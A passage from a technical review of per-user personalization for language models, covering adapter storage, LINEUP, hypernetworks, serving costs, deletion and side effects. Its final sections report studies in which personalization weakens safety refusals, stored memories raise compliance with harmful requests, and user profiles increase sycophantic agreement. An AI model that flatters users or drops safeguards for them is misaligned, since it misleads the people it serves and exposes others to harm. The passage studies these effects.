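| An eight-number code (LINEUP) | 8 | 16 MB | 151 MB |

Text also takes little space to store. Eight of FSPO's labelled pairs take up roughly 8 KB, so storing eight pairs for each of a million users would take about 8 GB.

A few solid-state drives can hold 8.4 TB, so storage alone rarely rules out private adapters on a model of this size. Bigger models need bigger adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025) assumes a model of 200 billion parameters and adapters about 1% as large, or 2 GB each. A million would take 2,000 TB. OPPU's adapter is only 0.06% of the size of its base model, though, so a small personal adapter for the 200-billion-parameter model would probably be much smaller than 2 GB.

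Private adapters are also far larger than the data a developer has about each user. A user who has chosen between two responses 40 times has provided at most 40 bits of information, or five bytes. The 270 past headlines of an average LaMP test user come to about 16 KB of text. Most of what an 8.4 MB adapter contains must be either common to many users or an arbitrary result of training.

### What users' adapters have in common

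Sui and colleagues measured the common part. They took OPPU adapters for 49 to 101 users on each of four LaMP tasks and held out some of the users. For each weight matrix, they found the 32 output directions along which the other users' adapters changed the model most. They then calculated how much of a held-out user's change lies in those directions:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\|Q^\top D\|^2}{\|D\|^2}$$

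D is the held-out user's change to the matrix (BA, times a scaling constant), the columns of Q are the 32 directions, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The 32 directions are 0.8% of the 4,096 available, and they covered 54.1% to 67.9% of the change, depending on the task. Random sets of 32 directions covered 0.78%.

As a control, Sui and colleagues pooled all the users' training examples, divided them at random among made-up users, and trained adapters on those. Directions from the made-up users covered only 14.3 to 21.0 percentage points less of the real users' changes than directions from real users did. So well over half of the overlap comes from what any adapter learns when it trains on this task with this model, and a smaller part comes from patterns that real users share.

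Sharing only the output directions would cut the adapter by only about half, from 65,536 numbers per weight matrix to 33,024. Each user would still need their own 8 by 4,096 matrix A, plus a 32 by 8 matrix to combine the shared directions. Reducing this to a handful of numbers requires sharing the input side as well, so that the user only chooses among complete, ready-made changes.

Sui and colleagues also tested whether each user consistently benefits from the same directions. For each question, they measured how much strengthening each of eight shared directions would reduce the loss, then ranked the directions. They compared these rankings between questions on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. On news categorization, rankings agreed at 0.400 for two questions from the same user and 0.059 for questions from different users. On film tagging, the figures were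 0.145 and 0.008. But 61.3% of the variation for news and 82.7% for films was between questions from the same user, so which direction helps depends more on the question than on the user.

### The two stages of LINEUP

Sui and colleagues built a method called LINEUP around these findings. It has a bank of 32 small adapters of rank 4, which they call factors and train jointly on many users. When a new user asks a question, LINEUP's first stage combines a few of the factors:

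1. The program summarizes the user's history as a list of 256 numbers, computed from the base model's frozen token embeddings.
2. A learned linear map turns this summary into a score for each factor, and the program keeps the best four or the best 16, depending on the task.
3. It adds another score, computed from the question, and keeps the best four.
4. It converts the four scores into weights that add up to 1 and applies the weighted sum of the factors to the model.

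The resulting adapter has rank at most 16, fits both the user and the question, and needs no training on the user. The factors are shared, like P-DPO's cluster embeddings, but they are adapters and their mixture changes with every question.

The second stage adds the private part, a code c of eight numbers. At one to three of the model's middle layers, it changes the internal vector h for certain tokens, such as the last seven, to

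$$h' = h + V c$$

where V is a 4,096 by 8 matrix that all users share. The program calculates a starting value for c from the user's history and then adjusts it with ten steps of gradient descent on examples from that history. Everything else stays frozen.

The table shows LINEUP's results with Llama 2 7B, averaged over three runs. PerFit, an earlier method, also shifts the model's internal vectors, but it stores 790,000 private numbers for each user.

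| LaMP task and measure | Task-adapted model | One retrieved item | OPPU | PerFit | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (accuracy) | 0.470 | 0.552 | 0.619 | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| Categorizing news (accuracy) | 0.783 | 0.817 | 0.801 | 0.818 | 0.822 |
| Predicting star ratings (error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.152 |
| News headlines (ROUGE-1) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
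| Titles of papers (ROUGE-1) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.524 | 0.564 |
| Paraphrasing tweets (ROUGE-1) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.526 | 0.594 |

LINEUP was ahead on every task, though only slightly on news and headlines. It also beat OPPU on LongLaMP's three longer writing tasks, with the largest gain on product reviews (ROUGE-1 of 0.402 against 0.346).

Most of LINEUP's improvement over the task-adapted model comes from the first stage. The shared factors alone reached an accuracy of 0.634 on film tagging, which is 94% of the improvement, and they accounted for 83% on titles. Training the eight numbers, instead of leaving them at their starting value, raised film-tagging accuracy by 0.006 and the ROUGE-1 of titles by 0.009. Longer codes brought no consistent gain. With 32 numbers instead of eight, accuracy on film tags rose slightly and the ROUGE scores for titles fell slightly.

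Sui and colleagues count 16 bytes per user, but the first stage also depends on the user's history. To avoid rereading that history for every question, a server would also have to store the 32 factor scores, which take another 64 bytes. This makes no practical difference to the total.

Sui and colleagues also cut each user's history to the earliest one, two, four, eight, 16 or 32 items. With one item, accuracy on news was 0.806 for LINEUP, 0.793 for OPPU, 0.783 for the task-adapted model and 0.679 for PerFit. With the full history, LINEUP reached 0.822. On headlines, LINEUP's ROUGE-1 was 0.219 with one past headline and 0.222 with all.

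On headline writing, OPPU scored 0.215 after training on a single past headline and 0.216 after training on the full history, compared with 0.186 for the task-adapted model. One headline reveals very little about a journalist's style, so most of the gain on this task probably comes from something else, such as further practice at writing headlines. The same may be true of LINEUP. Swapping in another user's history would show how much of the final score depends on the user's own history, but Sui and colleagues used swapped histories only in their preliminary analysis of the model's internal vectors, where a user's own history worked better than someone else's.

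Sui and colleagues also projected the storage for 1,024 users, counting shared parts but not the base model. LINEUP would need 151.2 MB, PerFit 1.61 GB and OPPU 8.60 GB. Because of its bank, LINEUP takes less space than OPPU only from 17 users onwards, and less than PerFit only from 95. Per-Pcs and MTA, which assemble a new user's adapter from other people's, would need 18.09 GB and 22.47 GB, because each user still ends up with a large private adapter.

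All of this training was supervised and used texts and answers from the users' histories. Nobody has shown that eight numbers are enough when the data are preference pairs. The closest comparison is P-DPO's cluster layout, whose ten weights predicted the simulated annotators' choices as well as 40,960 private numbers did.

### Writing an adapter from a profile

A hypernetwork removes the training run for each user by producing the adapter's weights directly. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, call their version Profile-to-PEFT. (The first author also led the work on OPPU.) It handles a question like this:

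1. The base model writes a summary of the user's preferences from their history, which the program can do in advance.
2. The program adds the past items most relevant to the question, and a frozen text encoder turns summary and items into one vector.
3. For each matrix that the adapter will change, the program attaches two learned vectors to the user's vector, one for the layer and one for the kind of matrix.
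4. A small network reads the result and outputs the adapter's A and B for that matrix.

To train this network, the program generates an adapter from a user's earlier history, applies it to the frozen base model, and measures how probable the user's later texts are under the adapted model. The gradient passes through the generated adapter into the network. Over many users, the network learns which adapter weights suit which kind of profile.

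Tan and colleagues tested Profile-to-PEFT on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with up to 200 users per task who were not in the training data. It averaged 0.580 accuracy on classification and 0.322 ROUGE-1 on writing, compared with 0.568 and 0.301 for OPPU adapters trained on those users' own data. Each method scored higher on five of the ten tasks. OPPU was clearly better at predicting star ratings, for example, but did worse than the base model with no adapter on tweets and Reddit posts.

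Sui and colleagues found Profile-to-PEFT less effective when they retrained it on Llama 2. OPPU beat it on five of six tasks, including film tagging by 0.619 to 0.521. Their test users had long histories, averaging between 56 and 960 items depending on the task, whereas Tan and colleagues picked users at random. This suggests that training an adapter on each user's own data works better for people with plenty of data and that generating one is the safer choice for everyone else, although the two studies also used different base models.

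Tan and colleagues also found that the variety of users in training mattered more than their number. Using all the training users instead of 20% made little difference. Drawing the users from 50 clusters of similar people instead of ten raised the classification F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from about 0.508 to 0.560 for test users unlike those in training. This fits Park and colleagues' theory, in which users must be diverse for the shared function to serve a newcomer well.

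They report that the method is 33 times faster at deployment than training an adapter for each user (OPPU). The server can generate an adapter for each request instead of storing them all, but it must store the network (308 million parameters, or 615 MB, in Sui and colleagues' setup) and each user's history. This takes less storage than OPPU once there are more than about 72 users.

### Generating the adapter on a phone

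Augenstein, Ding and colleagues at Google (2026) apply the same idea to language models on phones in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*. They were motivated by phones' limited memory. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB for everything it runs, the weights of one typical on-device model take up 3.2 GB, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than generating text.

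To save space, the hypernetwork reuses the phone's own language model as its text encoder, with a small extra adapter. The model reads up to eight of the user's past examples, and the hypernetwork averages the model's internal vectors into one. Small networks then turn this vector into 16 weights for each matrix of the user's adapter, which is a weighted mixture of 16 learned matrices. For a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, the added parts have 14.1 million parameters, or 1.4% of the model, and the generated adapter has 630,000. The phone runs the hypernetwork once and can then delete it, keeping the generated adapter.

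Training the hypernetwork takes the most compute, but it happens only once, on a server. Augenstein and colleagues got better results when they also trained the hypernetwork to imitate a model that had the user's examples in its prompt. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores out of 100 for rank-4 adapters on the one-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Titles of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
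| One adapter for everybody | 33.06 | 26.68 | 41.23 |
| One adapter, with the user's examples in the prompt | 32.57 | 23.06 | 41.03 |
| An adapter trained on the user's examples | 33.27 | 26.84 | 41.29 |
| An adapter from the hypernetwork | 34.08 | 27.70 | 41.74 |
| The same, from another user's examples | 31.93 | Not reported | Not reported |

The last row is the swapped-history control that LINEUP's main results lack. The adapter generated from another user's examples did worse than the adapter shared by all users, so the generated adapter carries information about the individual. Using the user's own examples gains about one point, or roughly one more matching word per hundred. The hypernetwork improved the score for 77% of users on reviews, 79% on Reddit posts and only 55% on titles.

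Private training was a weak baseline because each user's adapter got only two steps of gradient descent on eight examples, which Augenstein and colleagues defend as realistic for a phone. By another measure, the probability given to the user's own text, the hypernetwork was slightly worse than the shared adapter on reviews and Reddit posts.

Augenstein and colleagues expect a hypernetwork to fail for people unlike anyone in its training data, since it can only blend patterns it has learned from others. They think such users would need a policy fine-tuned on their own data.

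### Training a preference without running the language model

The methods so far mostly save storage or replace training with a forward pass. DPO for one user is slow even with LoRA because, although the adapter has few trainable parameters, each step still runs the whole language model forwards and backwards. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) remove the language model from this training loop in *Disentangling Preference Representation and Text Generation for Efficient Individual Preference Alignment*.

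The method first gives the model a list z of 32 numbers that influences what it writes. The model generates many responses to each prompt. A small encoder, made from the first two layers of the language model, learns to turn a response into a distribution over z, while an adapter learns to feed z back into the model so that it can reproduce that response. This step happens once and uses no preference data. Afterwards, similar responses have similar values of z, and a user's preferences over texts can be expressed as preferences over values of z.

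To learn one user's preferences, the program trains a copy of the encoder to predict a good z from the prompt alone. For each preference pair, it goes through these steps:

1. The original encoder gives one distribution over z for the chosen response and one for the rejected response.
2. The program draws several values of z at random from a standard normal distribution.
3. It scores each by how much more probable it is under the chosen response's distribution than under the rejected one's.
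4. It applies the DPO loss to these values, with a higher-scoring z as the chosen one and a lower-scoring z as the rejected one.

Suppose z is a single number whose distribution is centred on 1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The score is then e^(2z), so a draw of 0.5 scores 2.7 and a draw of −0.5 scores 0.37. DPO makes 0.5 more probable and −0.5 less probable. The normal distribution serves as the reference policy, and the calculation doesn't use the language model.

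The table shows how long each new preference took to learn on eight GPUs.

| Training method | Film reviews, GPT-2 (hours) | Dialogue, GPT-2 (hours) | Summaries, GPT-J 6B (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 1.12 | 0.76 | 7.02 |
| DPO on all weights | 0.50 | 0.52 | 5.69 |
| DPO with LoRA | 0.47 | 0.48 | 2.62 |
| DPO on z | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Quality didn't suffer on summaries, where DPO with LoRA raised the average win rate from 44.9% to 55.1% and DPO on z raised it from 46.7% to 56.0%.

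Preparation took about 42 hours for GPT-J, so the method saves time overall from about the 18th preference onwards. For Llama 3 8B, preparation took 26.22 hours and each new preference took 0.63 hours, compared with 4.27 hours with LoRA, so the method breaks even after seven or eight preferences.

One of these preferences was the pooled human preference. The others were labels such as "positive" or "entertaining" that classifiers and GPT-3.5 applied, not the preferences of individual users. Each came with tens of thousands of pairs. Real users provide far fewer, which shortens training. On the summaries, DPO with LoRA took 2.62 hours for 92,534 pairs, or about 0.1 seconds per pair, so 40 pairs would take about four seconds. For a million users with 40 pairs each, a single pass over the data would take about 9,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for DPO on z. DPO on z therefore saves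 compute, but with so few pairs per user, private training takes less than you would expect from the hours in the table.

The method might need a lot of storage. Two layers of GPT-J have about 400 million parameters, so if training changes all of them and the developer keeps a copy for each user, a million users would require about 800 TB, nearly 100 times as much as with private adapters. Training only a small part of the encoder would avoid this.

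### Serving many adapters from one model

A GPU works most efficiently when it processes many requests as a batch. A developer can merge a single adapter into the weights, but a batch from 32 users would need 32 merged models. The server instead computes W₀x for the whole batch together and adds each user's B(Ax) separately. At rank 8, computing B(Ax) takes 0.4% as many multiplications as computing W₀x.

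The difficulty is organizing those small multiplications. Early systems ran them one adapter at a time, which left the GPU mostly idle. According to Jaiswal and colleagues, the Punica system solved this by gathering the different adapters' matrices and multiplying them in one operation. Another system, S-LoRA, saves GPU memory by keeping thousands of adapters in the server's CPU memory, which is larger but slower, and copying to the GPU only those that the current requests need.

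Jaiswal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, measured the slowdown that remains. On a seven-billion-parameter Llama, processing a 2,000-token prompt took 2.7 times as long with a rank-128 adapter as with a rank-8 adapter. The extra multiplications should have added only about 6%, so most of the delay probably comes from moving data. Mixing ranks causes another slowdown, because Punica and S-LoRA size the work for the largest rank in the batch. When rank-8 requests shared a server with rank-128 requests, the slowest 5% of the rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for the first word than on a server with only rank-8 requests.

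Jaiswal and colleagues' system, LoRAServe, groups adapters of similar rank on the same servers, moves them as demand changes, and fetches missing ones from other servers over a fast network. It handled up to twice as many requests as existing systems and needed up to 50% fewer GPUs to meet the same speed targets. For personal adapters, a developer can avoid most of the problem more simply by giving every user's adapter the same small rank.

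In another respect, personal adapters are harder to serve than the adapters in that study, which belonged to products and business customers. The company that Jaiswal and colleagues analysed used over a thousand adapters, and for one base model the top five received more than 70% of requests. A company can merge popular adapters into dedicated copies of the model, but no individual user sends enough requests to justify a dedicated copy, so nearly every request in a batch needs a different adapter.

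Loading is manageable. If a million users send ten requests a day each, about 116 requests arrive per second. Loading 8.4 MB for each request moves about 1 GB per second across all the servers. With the 2 GB adapters that Jaiswal and colleagues assume for a large model, the same traffic would move about 230 GB per second.

Designs with small per-user components avoid this loading. P-DPO adds ten vectors to the input, and every request in the batch uses the same weights. LINEUP keeps its whole bank in GPU memory and mixes four factors for each request. Because the combination differs for every request, LINEUP still has the overhead of multi-adapter batches. Sui and colleagues' efficiency analysis covers only storage.

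### The price of putting choices in the prompt

FSPO needs no adapters at run time, but it makes the prompt longer on every request. Eight labelled pairs take up roughly 1,900 to 5,300 tokens, depending on the length of the responses, and the model has to process them before a question that may be only 20 tokens long.

Tan and colleagues' model took 32 milliseconds per question without personalization, 40 with a generated adapter and 36 with an OPPU adapter. It took 45 with two retrieved items in the prompt, 67 with a written profile added, and 462 with the user's whole history. So a short prompt takes little longer than an adapter, but a long one can take more than ten times as long. This favours keeping written descriptions in place of the pairs, as Singh and colleagues suggest.

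A server can avoid reprocessing the same examples by storing the internal vectors that the model computed from them, called the key–value cache. On Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about 0.5 MB per token at two bytes a number, so 1,900 tokens take 1 GB, about 120 times the size of an OPPU adapter. Newer models share these vectors between parts of the attention layers, which makes the cache several times smaller. It is therefore worth keeping the cache during a conversation, but not permanently for a million users.

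Long prompts also make small models' answers worse. In Augenstein and colleagues' tests, prompts with examples, up to 3,200 tokens long, lowered the ROUGE score in most settings with rank-4 adapters, even though they had trained the model to use such examples.

### When a user changes

*SPRInG* (Kim and Kim, 2026) measured how much the writing of 100 researchers and 100 product reviewers from LongLaMP changed over time, dividing each person's texts into five periods by date. Between the first and last periods, the average meaning of a researcher's abstracts shifted 7.1 times as much as it did between random parts of the same person's history. For reviews, the shift was 4.1 times the random amount, and tone, star ratings and style also shifted by more than twice the random amount.

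Kim and Kim caution that not every such change reflects a change in preferences. A researcher who moves to a new subject may still want the same kind of abstract. In *PRISM-X*, almost everyone still stood by what they had wanted from an AI model two years earlier. The topics people write about seem to change much faster than how they want an assistant to behave, so a policy fitted to preference pairs may need updating less often than one fitted to past writing.

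SPRInG keeps a private adapter up to date without retraining it on everything. When new texts arrive, it scores each one by

$$-\log\frac{p_{\text{adapter}}}{p_{\text{base}}}+\alpha\log p_{\text{base}}$$

where p_adapter and p_base are the text's probabilities with and without the user's adapter, averaged per token on a log scale, and α is a small weight that the developer chooses. The fraction is the same log-ratio that CoPE uses to judge how typical a text is of the user. The first term is therefore high for texts that the adapter doesn't yet expect from this person. The second lowers the score of texts that the base model finds very improbable, since these are often garbled.

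For example, with α = 0.1, SPRInG might score three texts. The first has a log-probability of −2.0 with the adapter and −2.4 without it, so the adapter already makes this kind of text more likely, and the score is −0.4 − 0.24 = −0.64. The second has −2.5 with the adapter and −2.4 without it, and scores 0.1 − 0.24 = −0.14. The third is full of typing errors. It has −5.9 with the adapter and −6.0 without it, and scores −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.70. SPRInG would train on the second text first. Without the α term, the third text would have ranked above the first.

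The program then trains the adapter on the highest-scoring share of the new texts and scores them again. Texts that still fit badly go into a buffer of limited size, where they replace the lowest-scoring items once it is full. When the user asks something, the program retrieves any similar items from the buffer and averages the model's word probabilities with and without them in the prompt.

In Kim and Kim's tests on writing reviews, SPRInG's ROUGE-L was 15.85% higher than the strongest continual-learning method's and 18.12% higher than retrieval's. Choosing which texts to train on improved results by 8.0% over training on all of them. Adding the buffer of stored texts improved results by up to 23.2% over the adapter alone, so much of the benefit came from those texts and not from the updated weights. When SPRInG finds relevant text in the buffer, its averaging step runs the model twice for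 every word.

Other designs take less work to update. With FSPO, the developer adds a new labelled pair to the prompt or replaces an old one. Profile-to-PEFT generates each adapter from the current history, so it needs only a new summary occasionally. LINEUP refits eight numbers in ten steps, though each step still requires a forward pass through the full language model and a backward pass through about half of it.

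### Replacing the base model

An adapter is a correction to particular weight matrices. If the developer switches to a model with matrices of another size, the old adapters don't fit. If the new model is a further-trained version of the old one, they fit, but the developer has to check whether they are still useful.

Replacing the model under a million private adapters therefore means repeating a million training runs, or about 9,000 GPU-hours on the earlier assumptions of 40 pairs each and a model like GPT-J. The developer must first retrain the shared task adapter under the private ones. It must also have kept every user's raw choices or texts, which removes a possible advantage of private adapters, being able to discard that data after training.

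If the base model is replaced, P-DPO, LINEUP and Zhang and colleagues' encoders all need new shared parts and then a new private part for every user. Making the private parts is quick for P-DPO's cluster weights and LINEUP's codes once the shared parts are ready. Profile-to-PEFT and FSPO need one new round of shared training and no training for individual users, because they store text about each user, which any language model can take as input.

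### Deleting one user's data

How hard it is to remove a user's data depends on which weights it helped train. An OPPU adapter is easy to delete, along with the history behind it, provided that the user's examples weren't used to train the shared task adapter. A CoPE adapter is also easy to delete, because CoPE takes its rejected responses from the model itself. Removal is harder with C-BPO, which trains each adapter on other users' texts as negative examples, so one person's reviews may have shaped hundreds of other people's adapters.

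With P-DPO, deleting a user's offset or cluster weights removes only part of their influence, because their choices also trained the shared adapter, e_0 and the shared bank. The only sure way to remove the rest is to retrain the shared parts without that user's data and then refit everyone else's embeddings, which work only with the old shared parts. A developer would probably collect deletion requests and do this at intervals. One user among thousands usually has little effect on the shared weights, but a user with unusual tastes may have a noticeable effect, and a developer can't easily prove that none remains.

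LINEUP and hypernetworks can keep a user's data out of the shared parts if the developer trains those parts on one group of people and serves another. Deleting the code and the history is then enough to remove anyone in the second group. FSPO separates user data from the model most completely, because Singh and colleagues trained it on invented users and a real user's choices exist only as text in the prompt.

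Operators of deployed systems would rather train on their actual users, which brings back the problem of deletion. Augenstein and colleagues recommend this for their hypernetwork so that fewer people fall outside its training data. They suggest adding differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the trained weights. This would make deletion less urgent, but it tends to reduce quality, and they leave testing it to future work.

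### The designs side by side

The storage figures assume a million users and a model of about seven billion parameters.

| Design | Training for a new user | Storage | Extra work per request | When the user changes | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private adapter (OPPU) | Gradient descent through the whole model | 8.4 TB | Load 8.4 MB and run a rank-8 adapter | Train again, perhaps on selected texts | Retrain every adapter |
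| Ten soft tokens (P-DPO) | Gradient descent on 40,960 numbers | 82 GB | Ten extra tokens | Refit the tokens | Retrain the shared parts and every user's tokens |
| Ten cluster weights (P-DPO) | Gradient descent on ten numbers | 20 MB, plus shared parts | Ten extra tokens | Refit ten numbers | Retrain the shared parts, then refit |
| Eight-number code (LINEUP) | Ten steps on eight numbers | 16 MB, plus 151 MB shared | Mix four of 32 shared factors | Refit eight numbers | Retrain the shared parts, then refit |
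| Hypernetwork (Profile-to-PEFT) | None | Each user's history as text, plus 615 MB shared | Generate and run an adapter | Use the new history | Retrain the hypernetwork |
| DPO on z | DPO on a small encoder | Up to 800 TB | Run the small encoder | Train the encoder again | Repeat the preparation and every user's training |
| Choices in the prompt (FSPO) | None | About 8 GB of text | Read 1,900 tokens or more | Add or swap a pair | Retrain the shared policy |

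## What goes wrong when a policy is fitted to one user, and would the usual tests show it?

Training on one person's choices changes weights that the model also uses to do arithmetic, recall facts and refuse dangerous requests. Few studies of personalization check whether this weakens those abilities. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) did check in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, and they call the loss a "personalization tax".

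### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues count eight methods, though they describe only seven:

- a pooled reward model
- a separate reward model for each user
- a shared reward model that reads the user's ID number
- Li and colleagues' reward model with user embeddings
- VPL
- a language model with three of the user's past choices in its prompt
- group preference optimization (GPO), a small transformer that learns across many users to predict choices from a few examples

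Most of these are reward models built on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. All of them predict choices, and none writes answers.

The three datasets differ mainly in how much their users disagree:

| | Personalized Soups | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6, synthetic | 5 real annotators | 8, played by reward models |
| Comparisons | 53,000 | 179,000 | 333,000 |
| At least one user disagrees with the others | 100% | 49% | 87% |
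| At least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often a majority vote matches each user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

Dong and colleagues define the room for personalization as the gap between how well a pooled model can predict users' choices and how consistent each user is. They doubt that people's repeat consistency exceeds 0.9. If we treat 0.9 as a rough ceiling on accuracy, personalization could gain three to nine points on the Reddit annotators. That may be why P-DPO's embeddings added so little when Li and colleagues trained on ten Reddit annotators' real choices.

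On the Reddit summaries, where users disagreed less, every method except the prompted model scored about the same. Where users disagreed strongly, the methods differed by up to 36%. Li and colleagues' reward model was the most accurate on all three datasets, beating the second-best method, separate reward models, by up to 6%. The prompted model was close to random guessing on all three. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited ability of a seven-billion-parameter model to learn from examples in its prompt. FSPO trains a policy to learn from such examples.

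Each method received 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs from a new PersonalLLM user. GPO came close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on 100,000 of that user's choices. Using the reward model of the most similar known user was barely better than using the pooled model. These synthetic users never contradict themselves, so 30 pairs from a real person would probably teach GPO less.

One PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a separate reward model captured them well. Li and colleagues' model, the best on average, captured them only partly. Its loss has the same generic part as P-DPO's, and that part trains the shared weights towards what most users choose. This could explain the shortfall, although Dong and colleagues did not test that explanation.

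### The tax, and whether policies pay it

To measure side effects, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that already did well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is clearly better. Its scores hardly changed after training on the Reddit summaries. Training on the two synthetic datasets made it much better at predicting the users' choices, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%.

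This evidence applies to policies only by analogy. A reward model that no longer penalizes unsafe answers is a problem when a policy is trained against it, because reinforcement learning will find those answers. DPO doesn't train the policy against such a model. Its loss compares the policy with the frozen reference policy, but only on the recorded pairs, so nothing in the loss keeps the policy from changing its answer to a chemistry question that the user never rated. A policy could therefore degrade in a similar way, but the 20% figure doesn't indicate by how much.

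The direct tests are more reassuring about knowledge than about safety. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies on personalized tasks, then tested them on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy changed by at most 0.06 for an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and fell by 0.35% to 0.60% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma. *Towards Effective Model Editing for LLM Personalization* (2025) edited a model's weights to add user preferences, and scores on four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks stayed about the same, but neither paper used DPO.

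The nearest evidence on safety comes from DPO on many users' pooled choices. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two versions of a model on votes from Chatbot Arena and measured how often they still refused unsafe requests. Refusals fell by 9.1 points in one version and 6.8 in the other. They fell by about one point on AdvBench, a test with blatantly harmful requests, and by 12 to 16 points on the unsafe half of XSTest. Fitting a policy to a single user who dislikes refusals could reduce them further than training on a crowd's votes. Personal information can also weaken safety without any training. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), assistants with harmless stored memories complied with harmful requests more often than assistants without them.

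### What a private adapter does to unrelated text

A LoRA adapter applies its change to every token the model processes, whether or not the text has anything to do with the user. In *User as Engram*, Bojie Li (2026) gave each of 20 invented users a rank-64 adapter that stored facts about them, on a 1.22-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning. The model's loss on ordinary web text more than tripled on average. Li counts 17 of the 20 users as worse off, but the smallest change in the listed range is an increase, which would mean all 20 were worse off.

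The second measure was indirect questions, such as where a user with a certain cardiologist should go for a heart check-up. On the untuned model, the adapters made answers to these questions worse for 85% of users. On four instruction-tuned models of three to eight billion parameters, the adapters made answers worse for between 0% and 20% of users, and average accuracy rose by 9 to 22 points. Bojie Li attributes the difference to a strong model's ability to answer such questions with its own reasoning, which hides the damage the adapter still does.

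The proposed alternative stores a user's facts separately from the skill of using them. An Engram model is a transformer with a large memory table. At certain layers, it uses the last few tokens it has read to look up rows in the table. Each fact occupies about 16 rows that only the right phrase triggers. All users share one LoRA adapter, which supplies the reasoning. This design added about 0.00005 bits per byte of loss on unrelated text, compared with 1.78 for private adapters, and answered indirect questions correctly 5.6 times as often.

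This suits facts better than preferences. A preference for short answers has no trigger phrase and should affect every reply, so it needs some of a LoRA adapter's wide reach. The adapters in the study also had eight times the rank of OPPU's and were trained for 1,500 steps per fact, far more than 40 preference pairs would need. Developers can still easily use the same measurement, comparing any adapter's loss on unrelated text before and after training.

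### A user who always picks the shorter answer

DPO can also push a preference too far. If a user always picks the shorter answer, DPO's loss is lowest when the margin m in favour of that answer is infinite, as with any perfectly consistent choice. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) describes the same problem in data that record each pair only once, where the fitted reward gap has to go to infinity and the policy's probability of writing the rejected answer goes to zero.

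Real users are less consistent, but an adapter with four million parameters can usually still fit 40 of their choices exactly, including mistaken ones, as long as no pair appears twice with opposite labels. The loss then has no finite minimizer for an inconsistent user either.

In practice, training slows before the margin m gets very large, because the gradient shrinks roughly as e^(−m). Ten times as many steps add only about 2.3 to the margin. But the margin is in units of implicit reward, so when β is small, even a modest margin corresponds to a large change in the odds. At β = 0.1, a margin of 5 means training has multiplied the odds of the shorter answer by e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹.

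A policy can also take a user's preference too far. If the user's pairs favor 100-word answers over 200-word ones, the data fit "shorter is better" and "about 100 words is right" equally well. A policy that learns the first rule ranks an empty answer highest, which is how P-DPO came to write zero-length summaries.

The remedies change how strongly the policy follows the rule but mostly leave the rule itself unchanged. Raising β shrinks the change in probability for a given margin, but the loss is still lowest at an infinite margin. The IPO loss has a finite target, and *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) uses it for this reason, since its training preferences were deterministic. But suppose the policy's implicit reward falls linearly with length and IPO has set the gap between a 200-word and a 100-word answer to its target of ½. An empty answer then scores another ½ above the 100-word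 one. This multiplies its odds relative to that answer by 2.7 at β = 0.5, by about 150 at β = 0.1, and by e^100 at the β = 0.005 that Singh and colleagues recommend for FSPO. The reference policy almost never writes an empty answer, so the outcome depends on whether the multiplier is large enough to outweigh that low probability.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) notes that IPO sets the same target of ½ for every pair, which exaggerates slight preferences and understates strong ones. A user's mild liking for bullet points would then count as much as their strong objection to being lectured.

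Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but developers normally stop when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. If the user also picks the shorter answer in the held-out pairs, that loss keeps falling while the answers shrink. Developers would have to check what the policy writes, for example its average length or its KL divergence from the reference policy. A shared term in the loss, like P-DPO's, keeps the weights useful for everybody, but Li and colleagues' model had one and still produced the empty summaries. I expect it would help more to add a few pairs in which a uselessly short answer loses, because they teach the policy that shorter isn't always better.

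### Flattery

Training a model on a user's own choices risks making it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user when it should correct them. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of sycophancy in three datasets of human choices. A language model graded how far each response validated the user. People chose the more validating response more often than the less validating one, but only by 10.6 points in a dataset of crowdworkers' choices, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers five countries. Much of that gap came from cases where the user was right.

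So pooled data push a policy only weakly towards flattery. Data from a single user may be different, because an average near zero can include both people who favour flattery and people who dislike it. When users made moral claims that the grader judged invalid, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured validation by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. If individuals differ as much as these groups do, fitting a policy to each person would give the most flattery to those who reward it.

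Giving a model information about the user also encourages it to agree with them, even without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph user profile before questions that invited wrongful agreement. Across 14 models, the profile raised the rate of such agreement by an average of 6.97 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Somebody else's profile made little difference. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles had a similar effect in some models but not all.

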